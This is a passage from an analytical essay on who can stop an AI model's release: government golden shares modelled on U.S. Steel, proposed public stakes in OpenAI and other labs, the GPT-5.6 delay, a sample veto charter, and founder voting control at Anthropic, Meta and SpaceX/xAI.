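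| U.S. Steel, since 2025 | Cutting the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest; changing the name or headquarters; leaving the US legally; moving production or jobs abroad; buying significant US competitors; some plant closures and sourcing decisions | Threatened in September 2025 | Company reversed its plan within weeks |

In September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, says the government then exercised its veto, and that 800 employees would otherwise soon have been out of work. In the Associated Press's more careful account, the company had said it would lay off none of the roughly 800 workers. After Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his power, it announced that it had "found a solution" and would keep supplying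 the plant. The White House credited the threat, while U.S. Steel declined to discuss it. The veto therefore worked without anyone formally using it, as credible vetoes usually do.

The share is also unusually personal. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* reports that the charter requires written consent from Trump or his representative while he is president, and that the power then passes to the Commerce and Treasury departments. In a letter to the company that November, Trump (2025) wrote "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold" the share. He delegated the consent powers to an under secretary of commerce. The share's other right is to name one director, and he used it to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer. The companies' summary had called this an "independent" director.

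A year later the share was affecting decisions outside its terms. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, reports that the share gave the steelworkers' union some job protection before bargaining started. But it does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears. Labour experts also thought the share could make the company slower to agree to higher wages, because it would be harder to cut investment in a downturn. One of them, Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University, called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president not known for supporting unions.

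The government's golden share in U.S. Steel has a strong legal basis. Under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, courts cannot review a president's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* concludes that challenges to the share would probably fail. But the law covers only foreign acquisitions, and the leading American AI companies are not for sale to foreign buyers. The government would need a new law or the company's agreement to get a golden share in OpenAI or Anthropic, unless a foreign investor sought a stake large enough to trigger a CFIUS review.

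### Five per cent or half

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might require an act of Congress. None of the other companies had said it would join.

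*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) summarises Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% of their equity into a public fund. The tax would apply once a company's annual AI sales reached $200 million, and a company with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency.

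Sanders wrote that his bill would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans (Fortune, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the bill, says the government would do this with its voting shares and board seats. Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support a 50% stake.

The two proposals involve very different amounts of money. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company is worth about $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as the Sanders bill requires of its own fund, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $6 a year from OpenAI's contribution. Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion, and a 5% payout from that would be about $1,000 each.

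Neither proposal lists model decisions that would need the government's consent. Avi-Yonah, a tax professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this is a mistake. He argues that the main benefit of public ownership is regulatory and that the government therefore needs a golden share in the leading AI firms, like those Britain held in its privatised utilities. He does not specify what the government could veto.

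### Sharing the money and stopping a model

Wu (2026) compares forms of ownership in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, written for the legal website Lawfare, and judges separately whether each redistributes AI's gains and whether it strengthens public oversight. The distinction is useful because supporters of a public stake often promise both, and most forms of ownership do only one well.

| Arrangement | Does it share the gains? | Can the government stop a model? | Does it learn early? |
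|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ordinary stake | Yes, modestly | No | No earlier than other shareholders |
| 50% stake with board seats | Yes, on a large scale | Only if its directors win a vote | Yes, if managers tell the board |
| Golden share with no economic value | No | Yes, for listed decisions | Only if the terms require notice |
| Licence | No, apart from fees | Yes, until the agency approves | Yes, from the application |

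Owning half the stock would be a clumsy way for the government to stop a release. Exactly half the votes can block a shareholder resolution but cannot pass one, and a launch doesn't need a shareholder resolution. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders normally elect no directors, so without the board seats the government could own half the shares and have no say in a launch. With the board seats, it would have to persuade directors who might meet only after the decision.

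The two aims can also conflict over time. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies rarely pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments the bill promises. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% in ten years. A golden share keeps its full power no matter who owns the company's other shares, but it would not fund those payments.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that the real issue is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public life. They defend public equity, noting that governments across Europe and Asia hold it, but criticise the Trump administration for taking stakes with almost no public debate. According to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), the US government owned stakes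 in 40 companies by November and had no exit strategy. Ownership alone would not give the public a say, because an official who votes the public's shares in private is no more accountable than the companies' managers.

### The objections of the R Street Institute

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that even a small government stake leads to stagnation, cronyism and decline. It rests the argument on three European companies:

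1. The German state kept a large holding in Deutsche Telekom after 1996. R Street says the company used its political backing to protect its old copper network, and that German broadband fell behind its neighbours' as a result.
2. Governments set up Airbus. When its A380 airliner ran more than two years late and lost the parent company an initial $7 billion, the French president and German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs.
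3. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20% for long enough to defeat a resolution backed by the carmaker's board. The resolution would have denied the state double votes.

R Street presents all of these cases as lessons about golden shares, but the states involved relied mainly on ordinary equity. France had to buy more stock because it didn't have a veto. The German state's dividends from Deutsche Telekom gave it a reason to protect the company's revenue, which a golden share with no monetary value would not have done. The cases are therefore better evidence against a 5% or 50% stake than against a narrow veto. Airbus is also an awkward example for R Street, which accepts that the company became a serious rival to Boeing.

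Granite City supports R Street's case better. There the government used a golden share to override the owner's commercial judgment and keep a plant running, which benefited the workers' home state. Avi-Yonah thinks some objections to public stakes are exaggerated, because the market for advanced chips is already far from free and a few companies dominate AI. The Harvard comment adds that a golden share can be more flexible than a fixed rule because the company can try to talk the government out of a veto. R Street fears that flexibility because an official who can approve or refuse for any reason can ask for something unrelated in return.

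R Street's most serious point concerns speech. People increasingly form their opinions with the help of AI models, so a government with power over an AI company could influence what the public believes. R Street asks whether models' outputs would change to suit the executive branch. A government can already put pressure on a company as a regulator or a large customer, but a broad veto would make this much easier. The best way to address this is to limit the veto to a few physical dangers and forbid the holder to attach conditions about content. The charter would have to contain both restrictions, and a court would have to be able to enforce them.

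### A regulator that profits from releases

A state with a financial stake would earn money from the releases it was supposed to judge. An opinion piece in GeekWire questions whether "a referee with money on the game will be neutral" and argues that no internal wall or expiry date would solve the problem. It also predicts that the government will favor the companies it part-owns over start-ups when it writes rules and awards contracts.

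The US government has already made something close to a security judgment in exchange for money. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold to China in return for export licences. If officials refuse such a licence on security grounds, the government now also loses that revenue.

Some of this conflict exists even without public ownership. Avi-Yonah cites the economist Dean Baker's argument that a 21% corporate tax already makes the government something like a partner in every profitable company. If a company pays the full rate, a 5% stake in its after-tax profits raises the government's total share from 21% to about 25%, and a 50% stake raises it to about 60%. By this measure, the conflict in OpenAI's proposal is modest, but under the Sanders bill the government would have a larger share of the profits than all private shareholders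 combined.

How much this matters depends on whether officials count harm to the public or only the fund's returns. In the earlier example of a testing threshold, a lower threshold lost the developer 190 units and saved it only 80, but saved society as a whole 1,600. With a half-stake, the fund would lose 95 units and save 40, so officials who cared only about the stake's value would reject the lower threshold, as the developer did, while officials who counted the full harm would easily accept it.

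Supporters can reasonably say that governments, unlike founders, answer to the people who would be harmed. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the Sanders bill, argue that a law passed by Congress would also be more transparent than Trump's deals and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Avi-Yonah adds that voters might blame a government that owns part of a company for failing to prevent a disaster. This would make officials more careful about models, though he raises it as a reason why politicians might not want the stake. But officials may give more weight to a dividend that arrives every year than to a disaster that might never happen or might happen after they leave office.

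The simplest remedy is to separate the financial stake from the veto. A fund could own non-voting stock and pay dividends, while a separate safety agency could hold a golden share with no monetary value. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, shares the senator's fear that AI will concentrate power among a few technology companies but differs sharply on the remedy. A government can tax or regulate an AI company without owning any of it.

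### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government held back an OpenAI model without owning a stake in the company. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. OpenAI said on Friday 26 June that it was delaying the full public launch at the government's request, according to *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (The News International, 2026). Only a small group of vetted partners, whose details OpenAI had given to the authorities, would get access at first.

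*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That is a veto over each customer, which is more power than the U.S. Steel charter gives Trump over steel buyers. Lutnick, who had delivered the threat over Granite City, also reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval.

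The government had little legal authority for this. Review under the June executive order was voluntary, so OpenAI could formally have refused the request.

Refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, because the government had just imposed the first American export controls on an AI model. Under those controls, its rival Anthropic's best products, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were offline worldwide for most of June, and Anthropic got them back at the start of July. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat a polite request as an order. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI kept formal authority over GPT-5.6, but the administration had real authority.

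Altman linked a wider release to how the limited one went, so OpenAI could get out of the restriction by showing that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the restriction on GPT-5.6 kept the public from OpenAI's best model for at most ten weeks.

It is encouraging that officials stopped a launch within days, while Anthropic's trustees would need several steps to do the same. But a company under this kind of pressure has no published standard to meet and no judge to appeal to, and the public cannot tell a security concern from a favour or a grudge. Six days after the delay, the Financial Times reported the talks about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, which Altman had discussed with Lutnick and other officials. The idea was more than a year older than the delay, so there is no reason to think it was a payment for approval. Still, a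 company should not be discussing a gift of about $40 billion with officials who are deciding which of its customers may use its new product.

### What a court would have to hear

Congress could replace informal pressure with a legal power. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected that the evaluators who test models would not need a licence, which would let a company pick a lenient one. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

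Supporters of a court requirement have a good argument after GPT-5.6. A judge would make officials state their reasons and produce evidence, and a president could not delay a model because its maker had annoyed him. A company would know in advance what the government had to prove.

But the standard of proof is very high for this kind of danger. If, as before, blocking a safe model loses 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one loses 200, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. A court that asked whether catastrophe was more likely than not would allow the release of a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, even though the expected loss is 80 units from releasing it and 0.6 from blocking it.

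The word "imminent" adds a second difficulty. A model that could help someone design a weapon might do so a year after its release, or never, so the government might be unable to show that any disaster was close until somebody had started to cause one. Showing this is even harder for internal use, because damage from a model that is quietly improving its successor may not look imminent to anyone outside the company.

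Officials who could block a model on a 0.5% suspicion could block nearly anything, so lowering the standard would bring back the problem the court was meant to solve. A sensible compromise is to tie the standard to the length of the block. An agency could stop a model for two weeks on reasonable suspicion without going to court. To continue, it would need a judge's approval, and stronger evidence the longer the block lasted. A mistaken two-week block would do limited harm, and the agency could use the time to test the model, giving the court evidence besides the company's own results.

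### A sample veto

A golden share could put similar rules into a company's charter. The following hypothetical terms borrow the narrow purpose, deadlines and right of appeal from the Belgian case:

> 1. The company issues one Class S share to the AI Safety Office, a public agency whose head serves a fixed term. The share carries no economic rights, and only an act of Congress can cancel or transfer it.
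> 2. The company needs the Office's written consent before it (a) uses a covered model internally for anything except safety testing, (b) copies the model's weights to any person or site not on a list the Office has approved, or (c) gives customers access to the model.
> 3. A new model is covered if it takes more computing power to train than the company's strongest approved model. Any model is covered if the company, or an Office evaluator working inside it, finds the model capable of automating most of the company's research, helping to cause mass casualties, or breaking into well-defended networks unaided.
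> 4. The Office has 14 days to answer. It may extend this once, by 60 days, if it gives written reasons. If it does not answer in time, the company may go ahead with (a) or (c), but not (b).
> 5. The Office may refuse only because of a risk of mass casualties, serious damage to essential services, or loss of human control over the model. It may not set conditions on the opinions a model expresses.
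> 6. The company may appeal to a court, but a refusal stands until the court rules.

Paragraph 3 covers large new models automatically so that managers cannot avoid the veto by declining to test them. An evaluator inside the company can also catch a smaller model that is unexpectedly capable. The full 74 days is about as long as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, so the Office would have time for a serious investigation.

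Paragraph 4 treats silence differently because some decisions are easier to reverse. Suppose the Office reviews 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, and always judges correctly when it answers but fails to answer in one case out of five. Its silence would let 10 dangerous models through if it meant consent, and block 190 safe ones if it meant refusal. Consent is therefore the better default only when letting a dangerous model through would do less than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That might be true of a release the Office could stop a few days later, but it is unlikely once someone else has copied the weights. Even a few days of public access could be too many for a model that could help with a pandemic weapon, so the drafters might want silence to mean refusal there too.

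At the hypothetical laboratory, the terms would have covered the model on Monday because of its size. On Tuesday the research manager could not have let colleagues use it in their projects, and the Office's evaluator would have known about the request. That is much better than a board finding out on Friday. However, the training run would have continued, because the terms do not cover training. The drafters could add training to the terms, but the Office would then have to approve experiments before anyone knew what they would produce.

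The veto is also easiest to evade for internal use. A team could call ordinary research "safety testing", and some work would be both. If the company broke the rule, a court could do little to undo the effects. Under U.S. Steel's charter, an act without the required consent is "null and void". This works for legal acts such as a merger or a change of headquarters, which exist only because the law recognises them. But declaring a week of internal research void would not remove the resulting improvements from the next model's code. The company would have to build the veto into its software, so that staff could not run a covered model outside the test environment until the Office entered its own approval.

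The terms work best for weight transfers, which are rare, easy to define and very hard to reverse. The approved list lets the company move copies between its usual data centres without asking each time. But the veto fails when the recipient is the government. If a defence ministry demanded the weights, the company would be asking one part of the state to protect it from another, and the president might be able to dismiss the head of the Office. A transfer to any government should therefore also need the consent of a body the government did not appoint, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee.

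For a public release, the terms would have changed the procedure in the GPT-5.6 episode more than its speed. Officials could still have stopped the launch at once, but they would have had to name one of three dangers within 14 days or let it go ahead. Lutnick could not have approved customers one at a time without giving reasons, and OpenAI could have appealed. The government would also have lost its ability to trade approval for something else, so an administration that already gets what it wants by calling companies has little reason to ask for a share like this.

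## Founders with voting control

A company will issue a veto share like the sample one only if the people with most of its votes agree or a law compels it. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, founders hold most of the votes but own less than half of the stock. Anthropic's founders gained a majority of their company's general votes in November 2026, although the trust still chooses most of the directors.

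### Ten votes a share

Shareholders normally get one vote per share. Supervoting stock carries more, often ten, and companies usually reserve it for founders and early investors. Suppose a founder holds 12 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 88, with one vote each. The founder owns 12% of the company but casts 120 of the 208 votes, or 58%. Under this arrangement, a founder who owns more than one-eleventh of the stock (about 9.1%) has a majority of the votes.

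New shares can erode that majority. If the company sells another 50 one-vote shares, the founder has 120 of 258 votes, or 47%, and loses control. Founders can avoid this by having the company issue shares without votes, as Google began doing in 2014.

### One share for seven founders

Voting control was harder for Anthropic's founders to secure, because outsiders had supplied so much of the company's money. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person close to the company who put Dario Amodei's stake at roughly 2% in August. That is one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades.

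By the time of the offering, the seven founders together owned about 9% of the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), roughly a third of the stock has no general vote, including Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4%. Ten-vote shares would therefore have given the founders about 62% of the votes. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the recipients got one-vote shares, the founders would be left with about 22% of the votes.

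A company owned by the seven founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters regardless of how much stock the founders own or how many new shares Anthropic sells. The share has no claim on profits. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, so the share is now in force. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which brings them to about 57% of the vote when they all agree. The design follows one at the data-analysis company Palantir, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir's three founders hold stock with a variable number of votes, which keeps them just under half of the vote.

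A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people who together own about 5% of Anthropic can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders back it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes. Public investors can therefore decide a general vote only when no four of the founders agree.

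The share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can leave the company by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The limit on selling is generous, since Lichtenberg reports that founders can give away 98% of their stock and keep their say. As founders leave, fewer of them are needed to direct the share, from three when five remain to two when three remain.

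| Decision at Anthropic | What the Class F share controls | What the trust's directors control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Three of the seven seats | Nothing directly; the trust itself fills the other four seats |
| Selling or merging the company | Can block it | Can refuse to propose it |
| Amending the charter | Can block most changes | Can refuse to propose them |
| Dismissing the chief executive | No vote | Four of seven votes |
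| Training, using, releasing or pausing a model | No vote | Four of seven votes, if the board takes up the matter |

The trust has four seats to the founders' three, a majority of one, and Zinner notes that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If that approval were withheld, the trust's directors would need the support of one of the founders' directors.

The Class F share stops outside investors from replacing the founders' three directors or forcing a sale, but it gives the founders no direct vote on a model. Their daily influence over models comes from their jobs, since Dario Amodei is one of the two people who approve risk decisions. In a serious dispute, the founders' power to overrule the trust with the employees' help matters more than the 50.1%.

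### Meta under Mark Zuckerberg

Meta has the ordinary version of supervoting stock, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share, according to Open MIC, which campaigns for technology companies' accountability to shareholders. Meta's directors and executives held 341.8 million Class B shares in April, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), and nearly all of these are Zuckerberg's. These shares make up about 13.5% of the company's stock. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on PRI's website, puts his share of the votes at more than 61%.

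Holders of about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in Meta's annual meeting in May (Meta (2026)). Each Class B share carries ten votes, so the Class B shares carried 3,423 million votes in total. A proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would have received only 34% of the votes even if every Class A holder present had voted for it.

Founder voting control has mattered in practice at Meta. The investors behind a 2025 human-rights proposal calculate that it won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg (*Meta SEC Filing*, 2026). If turnout was similar to 2026's, that was about 16% of the total vote. In 2026, Meta's board opposed a proposal on ending the dual-class structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. Shareholders rejected a slate of outside proposals at that year's meeting, according to Barchart (2026).

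Meta's board can formally order the company to stop training or releasing a model. It has a risk and strategy committee, and the directors told shareholders they had overseen Meta's AI strategy, including its frontier models. But Zuckerberg is chairman as well as chief executive, and if the directors stopped a model against his wishes, he could use his votes to replace them. They could still delay him, which would be of some use in an emergency.

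Meta's most consequential model decisions have been about whether to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an essay that open source was the right path for AI, and Meta released the weights of its Llama models. A year later he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The New York Times reported the same month that leaders of his new AI laboratory had discussed replacing Meta's strongest open model with a closed one, a change that would need his approval. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the laboratory's first model, without publishing its weights.

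Others at Meta shaped this change, and competition may have mattered as much as safety. But Zuckerberg announced both positions, and no shareholder or outside body had the power to reject either. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the case for an independent check is stronger when a founder wants to release them than when he wants to withhold them.

### SpaceX and xAI under Elon Musk

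Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX on 2 February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Musk can elect the remaining directors too, as long as he holds most of the combined votes.

Musk holds 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, according to a letter from overseers of investment funds described in Fortune (2026). Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) puts his share of the votes at 85%. Either share is far more than he needs for control. His control should also grow over time, because Class B shares become one-vote shares when their holders sell them to anyone except Musk.

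SpaceX protects its founder from dismissal more than Meta does. Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, at least until he replaced the directors. At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds that majority. The board can still vote to stop a model, but it can't dismiss Musk if he ignores the vote.

Other shareholders can't do much afterwards either. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws require anyone who submits a shareholder proposal to have held at least 3% of the voting shares for six months, which is $30 billion of stock for every trillion dollars the voting shares are worth. The proposer must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk together holds at most 21%, so the proposer has to solicit Musk.

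Shareholders must give up jury trials and class actions in most disputes with the company. To win a suit against a director over a business decision, they have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. They would probably lose a suit against a director who carelessly let the company release a dangerous model.

xAI once had a legal duty to the public. It started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped this status by May 2024. A company whose owner controls the votes can abandon that form.

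At xAI, as at Meta, the founder announces the main model decisions. In August 2025 Musk said on X, his social network, that xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5 and would publish Grok 3's in about six months. That winter, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff that the image generator was too restricted. X limited the feature in January 2026, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Nobody inside the company had restricted the dangerous feature before governments pushed it to, and by then people had been hurt.

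| | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceX, including xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the stock | About 9%, among seven people | About 13.5% | About 42% |
| Founders' share of general votes | 50.1%, plus their Class A votes | About 61% | 79% to 85% |
| Directors they can elect | Three of seven | All | All |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board | The board, until Zuckerberg replaces it | Musk |
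| Who inside the company can stop a model against the founders' wishes | The trust's directors, unless founders and employees overrule the trust | The board, briefly | The board in form, probably nobody in practice |

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders wanted an outside check that their parent company, Google, didn't want. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014 on condition that Google set up an ethics and safety board. Google never published the members' names.

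DeepMind's ethics board may have been very powerful on paper. Hal Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google: the battle to control artificial intelligence* that a confidential agreement put any AGI DeepMind built under the board's control. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had a clause triggered by AGI, but DeepMind's agreement would pass control to a body meant to protect the public.

But the board hardly existed. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes one meeting at SpaceX, with Musk among the members, after which Musk considered the board worthless. Within months he was helping to found OpenAI, which made him a competitor.

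DeepMind's leaders then sought more independence for the whole laboratory. Parmy Olson (2021), in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, reported that they spent years negotiating for a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. An internal body made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

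Google could end these talks because it owned DeepMind and paid for its research. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Google had residual control, and DeepMind was asking it to give up some of that control without getting anything in return. The founders had much more leverage before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. They could have resigned in 2021, as OpenAI's staff later threatened to do to get Altman back, but they had no comparable mass revolt behind them.

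The ethics agreement was also hard to enforce. A parent company controls both sides of a contract with a wholly owned subsidiary, so the subsidiary is unlikely to sue if the parent breaks it. DeepMind's founders needed someone else who could enforce the agreement, such as a regulator or an independent trustee. If the founders were parties to it themselves, they could have sued, but the defendant would have been their employer, Google.

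### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI ethics. The council was supposed to meet four times that year, but Google dissolved it on 4 April, before the first meeting.

The immediate cause was a dispute over the council's members. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google said the council couldn't work as it had hoped and that it would start over.

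Google's council had no power to stop a model, so closing it had little direct effect. The company's managers had created it and could abolish it with a blog post. A council with fixed terms and its own budget might have survived the dispute, because Google would have had to persuade the members to leave or wait for their terms to end.

Employees at Google have had more success than outside advisers. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. Page and Brin have held just over half of Alphabet's votes throughout, so outside shareholders could not have forced either decision.

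At least one outside check has survived under a founder with voting control. Since January 2021, Meta's Oversight Board has made binding rulings on whether Facebook and Instagram should remove particular posts. A trust that Meta funded pays for the board. But Mark Zuckerberg gave up only small decisions to it. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could not veto the change, and it later complained that Meta had announced it hastily. A similar body for AI models would have to rule on whole releases, which are worth far more to a company than a disputed post.

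### Can founders afford to say no?

The argument for founder control is that a careful founder can refuse to sell a dangerous model without being fired for it. Outside investors may want the revenue, and an ordinary board that answers to them may give in. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

There is some evidence for this, but not much. Ya Libnan quotes Anthropic's explanation that it chose not to develop commercially attractive image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. This shows a willingness to give up revenue, although a company with limited computing power would have had to give up something anyway. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview, but that was well before its founders had the Class F share. Anthropic's share price rose after Amodei announced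 the training delay, so that decision didn't test whether he needed protection from investors.

Economists usually worry when someone controls a company but owns little of it, because that person bears only a small part of any loss. With a dangerous model, a small stake can be an advantage, because a founder with less to lose should find it easier to wait. If a delay reduced each company's value by $100 billion, Musk would lose about $42 billion, Zuckerberg $13.5 billion, and one of Anthropic's founders about $1.3 billion, or $270 million after giving away 80% of the stock. But founders also care about winning, fame and their place in history, and giving away shares doesn't reduce those motives.

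At Meta, outside investors have often been more careful than the founder, which contradicts another of the argument's assumptions. In 2026, investors proposed that Meta report on its use of data in AI and on hate on its platforms, and the board opposed both proposals. Ya Libnan also reports that Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject. These investors mainly wanted reports, not a halt to any model. But large funds own shares in thousands of companies and would lose money if one AI developer damaged the whole economy, so they have a financial reason to care about harm that the developer doesn't pay for.

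The objection to founder control is that nobody can stop a founder who makes a bad decision. An ordinary board might also release a dangerous model, but shareholders could replace the board before it released another. At SpaceX, the other shareholders would have to wait for Musk to change his mind or give up his shares.

Founder control also looks worse across an industry than at one company. Suppose five companies can build a model that could help start a pandemic, and each has a founder with an 80% chance of refusing to release it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. Ordinary boards might do even worse, but a law or an outside veto can restrain all five companies at once, whereas founder control helps only at companies with careful founders.

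A company could keep most of the benefit of founder control by leaving founders enough votes to prevent investors from punishing them for caution, while requiring an independent body's consent to release a model above a stated threshold. Anthropic is closest to this, since the founders' votes protect them from investors and the trust's directors can stop a release. However, the release goes ahead unless those directors act to stop it.

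### What share prices can't measure

Investors have long argued about whether multi-class companies perform better. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

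These returns don't show that founder control caused the companies' success. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand extra votes because investors badly want the shares, while founders of weaker companies have to accept one vote per share. The promising companies might have done just as well with ordinary stock.

Any benefit also seems to fade. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class ones when they went public, but lost that advantage within six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, 2019) found that ageing dual-class companies also became less efficient and less innovative than ageing single-class ones. As the business changes, a founder's original insight may become less useful, but the founder keeps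 the same voting power.

Research finds that the advantage of founder control disappears over time on average, so critics of permanent control often recommend that the extra votes expire after a fixed number of years. Meta has been public for 14 years, well past the point at which the average advantage disappeared. Anthropic's Class F share expires when too few founders remain, not on a set date, so it could last for decades. Averages don't describe every company, and Meta has been very profitable for much of its time as a public company, but the research gives investors little reason to accept control without a time limit.

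None of these studies measures safety. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so they account for harm to other people only if the company is likely to lose money over it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A company that releases a dangerous model without such losses may have better returns than one that holds the model back.

Rare disasters are also hard to see in past returns. Suppose 100 companies each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of causing a catastrophe. There is a 74% chance that none of them does so over three years, in which case a researcher would find 100 apparently safe companies. Better evidence would come from comparing how often founder-controlled companies and others delay models after bad test results, report accidents and let outsiders check their claims. This comparison would still depend heavily on individual cases, because only a few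 companies are at the frontier and most of them publish little about the models they hold back.

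## Key-person risk

Founders like Musk and Zuckerberg have formal power, but people without special shares can matter as much, such as the safety officer who must approve a release or the one director who might switch sides. Companies usually describe key-person risk to investors as a threat to the business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its risks. When a company has a dangerous model, its dependence on one person is also a risk to people outside the company.

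### Four different problems

Key-person risk covers four problems. The person may leave or die, they may stay and judge badly, or their interests may change, as when a trustee hopes for a job at the company. It may also be impossible to remove the person because staff or investors would follow, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023.

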